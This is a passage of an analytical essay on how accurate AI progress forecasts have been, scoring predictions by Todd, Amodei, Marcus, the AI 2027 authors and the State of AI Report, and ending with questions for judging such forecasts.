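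Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that when a score grows by a constant factor, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

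His median forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may have been too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025. The table compares a survey's median forecasts for that year with the actual results. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and the last from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

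| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |

One forecast was almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

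In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata reaches the opposite conclusion to Todd's, finding that most of the forecasts she collected about 2025 overestimated progress. The two results are compatible because the forecasts come from different people. Todd relied mostly on panels and surveys, whose members have to give a number whether or not they expect anything dramatic. jessicata collected striking public statements, which people who expect little to happen rarely make.

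### What happened to the leaders' dates?

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The deadline passed that September, and jessicata marks the forecast as false. Some of her readers argued about whether he meant lines of code or useful work, and at which companies. But the forecast was wrong even for his own company, since Wiblin reported in July 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code there.

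Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". As of December 2026, AI agents still can't reliably run a shop.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists both forecasts as misses, along with Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The last verdict is debatable, since programmers began handing substantial projects to agents in December 2025. The site also lists a miss by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023.

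Only one of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026 came true. This 20% success rate means little because the sample is very small and the site's editors choose the loudest predictions.

Leaders have also been right when many experts were not. Altman's June 2025 forecast of systems with "novel insights" in 2026 has come true in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics, a forecast Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

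Under Todd's rule for reading leaders' forecasts, "six months" could become 18, either because leaders underestimate the time by a factor of up to three or because everything takes up to a year longer than they expect. Forecasts for a few months ahead can't show which adjustment is right for a few years ahead, when the two give very different dates. In January 2025 Amodei expected models to overtake people over the following two or three years (2027 or early 2028). An extra year would move the later date to early 2029, while tripling the time would move it to 2034.

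### How accurate is *AI 2027*?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how AI might develop. They have since compared the story's many numbers with real events. In their scoring, 100% means a measure is advancing as fast as in the story, and 50% means half as fast.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace the story predicted. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, which put events roughly two to five months behind the story sixteen months after its publication. This is impressive for such a detailed forecast, and some things went faster than predicted. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

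The overall score depends partly on judgement. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised it from 65% to 75%. In August the forecasters left out older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best real score was 74.5%. Dropping that prediction would by itself raise the average, although new data also contributed to the increase.

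In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes compute a top priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters have seen no sign of this. The most dramatic part, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, is set in 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

### How well have sceptics done?

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 as correct. jessicata also scores one of them as correct, the prediction that no AI system would manage more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

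Sixteen out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the predictions were that something would not happen. If 17 dramatic events each have a 10% chance of happening in a year, someone with no understanding of AI who says no to all of them will be right about 15 times on average. Such forecasts fail badly when progress is fast, as it was in mathematics.

Marcus also predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the AI bubble. Investment and revenue have grown enormously since then, but he added that valuations might rise before they fell. Because he set no deadline for the fall, no rise in share prices can prove him wrong. His prediction that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 is much easier to test.

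Andrej Karpathy forecast that useful agents were a decade away, then dropped the forecast unusually quickly and publicly. By December 2025 he was writing that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin made a similar mistake. He spent weeks preparing an episode about why experts had become more doubtful about AGI, and the mood reversed as he was finishing it. He says opinion about AI has swung back and forth since 2021, partly independently of the technology. For example, GPT-5 was exactly on trend, but the public thought it was a flop.

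Professional forecasters also tend to change their predictions together. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, tracked well-known forecasters' predicted dates for AGI. During 2025, almost all of those who changed their dates moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These revisions were partly responses to the same news, like those that followed METR's report in November, so they are not independent evidence.

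### Does a good record make an AGI date more reliable?

Todd is judging a debate he took part in. He published a case for AGI by 2030, critics accused him of believing company hype, and he now finds that the critics' side was further off. He also chose which forecasts to count. These are reasons to check his selection but not to dismiss his findings, since his numbers are public and he reports his own failures prominently.

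A bigger problem is that most of the forecasts he scored concern revenue and benchmarks, and most benchmark tasks have checkable answers. Someone could have predicted every FrontierMath score correctly and still be wrong about how soon AI will manage staff or choose good research questions. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, because it hasn't happened.

Accuracy in short-term forecasting is also hard to link to expertise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. So we can't use their short-term records to decide which group to believe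 about the longer term.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the same difficulty with AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill fades as questions become more unusual, and the date of AGI is a very unusual question for people as well as for AI.

### Six questions to ask about a forecast

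1. What exactly does the speaker predict? The writer of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) set tests that leave little room for argument. One was for AI to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems did so in July. Another was to create ten hours of high-quality text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, which no system had done when the writer checked.
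2. By when? "Soon" can never be wrong. A deadline is more useful with a probability, because someone who gives an event a 30% chance isn't refuted if it fails to happen.
3. Who could check it? The best judge is someone other than the speaker, using a rule that both sides accepted in advance.
4. What evidence is public? A single number can mislead if the speaker leaves out how it was obtained. Voss reports that OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. With the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, the benchmark's owners measured 62.7%.
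5. What does the speaker gain? It is only fair to ask the same about whoever disputes the claim.
6. How did the speaker's earlier claims fare? The full list matters, including the dull ones. Speakers remember their hits, and their critics remember the misses.

A speaker's interests hardly matter when the evidence is public and strong. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone with a proof-checking program can confirm that the proof is valid. When the evidence is private, as with the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted, outsiders have to rely mostly on the speaker's interests and record.

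### "AGI 2027"

The *State of AI Report* is a widely read annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Each edition ends with predictions for the next 12 months, which are graded in the following edition. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions, including one whose full text is "AGI 2027."

The State of AI Report's prediction "AGI 2027" includes neither a definition of AGI nor a probability. The report's website describes its predictions as "falsifiable", and most of them are, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule about who is liable when an AI agent buys something. But without a definition, "AGI 2027" could mean that a company announces AGI, that AI does most valuable work or that it beats experts at everything. The deadline is also unclear, because the next edition should appear in autumn 2027 and a system that arrived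 that December would still fit the wording.

Benaich's team will itself grade the prediction. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) points out that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote down its definition before giving a date. Lee also notes that the report counts a prediction with several conditions as a hit only if all of them are met, which is a sensible rule but doesn't help with a prediction that has no conditions.

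The team has graded even its precise predictions generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small model would match the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The best candidate scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the team counted the prediction as correct.

Its overall record is respectable for such specific predictions. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Only two of the ten in the latest batch were hits. This record is little help in judging forecasts about AGI, because predicting company deals and product launches is a different skill.

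The public evidence in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) doesn't support a confident date for AGI. The report cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's measured model development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Benaich also writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, and that he is still waiting for agents to develop scientific taste. He discloses that he has invested in AI companies since 2013, including several he names in the report, so early AGI would probably make him richer.

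Benaich's prediction "AGI 2027" adds nothing to the evidence, because it doesn't include how confident he is or what would prove him wrong. It may still turn out to be true. Lifland and colleagues, who define what they mean, give a substantial chance that AI will match top experts at almost everything before 2028. Two of Benaich's other predictions are far more informative. He predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a new model, which would be direct evidence of learning on the job. He also predicts that a team of AI agents, setting its own agenda, will do better model research than a team led by people with the same time and compute.

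### "Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034"

This headline appeared above Voss's article of 12 October 2026. Voss explains that the researcher, Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. A reader who saw only the headline would think that one of the best-known believers in early AGI had just lost confidence.

The article switches between milestones. Its headline and opening are about AGI, but further down 2034 becomes the date for superintelligence, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s.

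Kokotajlo's real forecasts are easy to find. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct similar errors in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. His median date for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and December 2030 in January 2026, so he had moved it back by about two and a half years, not seven.

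The "2027" came from confusing the most likely year with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of the next two years and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. Comparing an old "most likely" year with a new median makes the forecaster seem to have changed their mind even if they haven't.

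The "2034" date probably reflects Lifland's view, not Kokotajlo's. The project's website used to show a run of its model with Lifland's inputs, and several newspapers mistook this for Kokotajlo's view. jessicata quotes Lifland's description of such a run, in which an automated coder arrives in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The October article gives the same dates.

Kokotajlo had also moved his dates earlier twice since January, most recently in August, so the headline got the direction of his latest changes wrong. Still, his record gives some reason for caution about any single revision. His median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before he pushed it back to the end of 2030.

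Nothing suggests that Voss meant to mislead anyone. A forecaster retreating from his own famous date makes a good story, and other newspapers had already printed it. But the correction had been online for nine months, and the August forecast for eight weeks.
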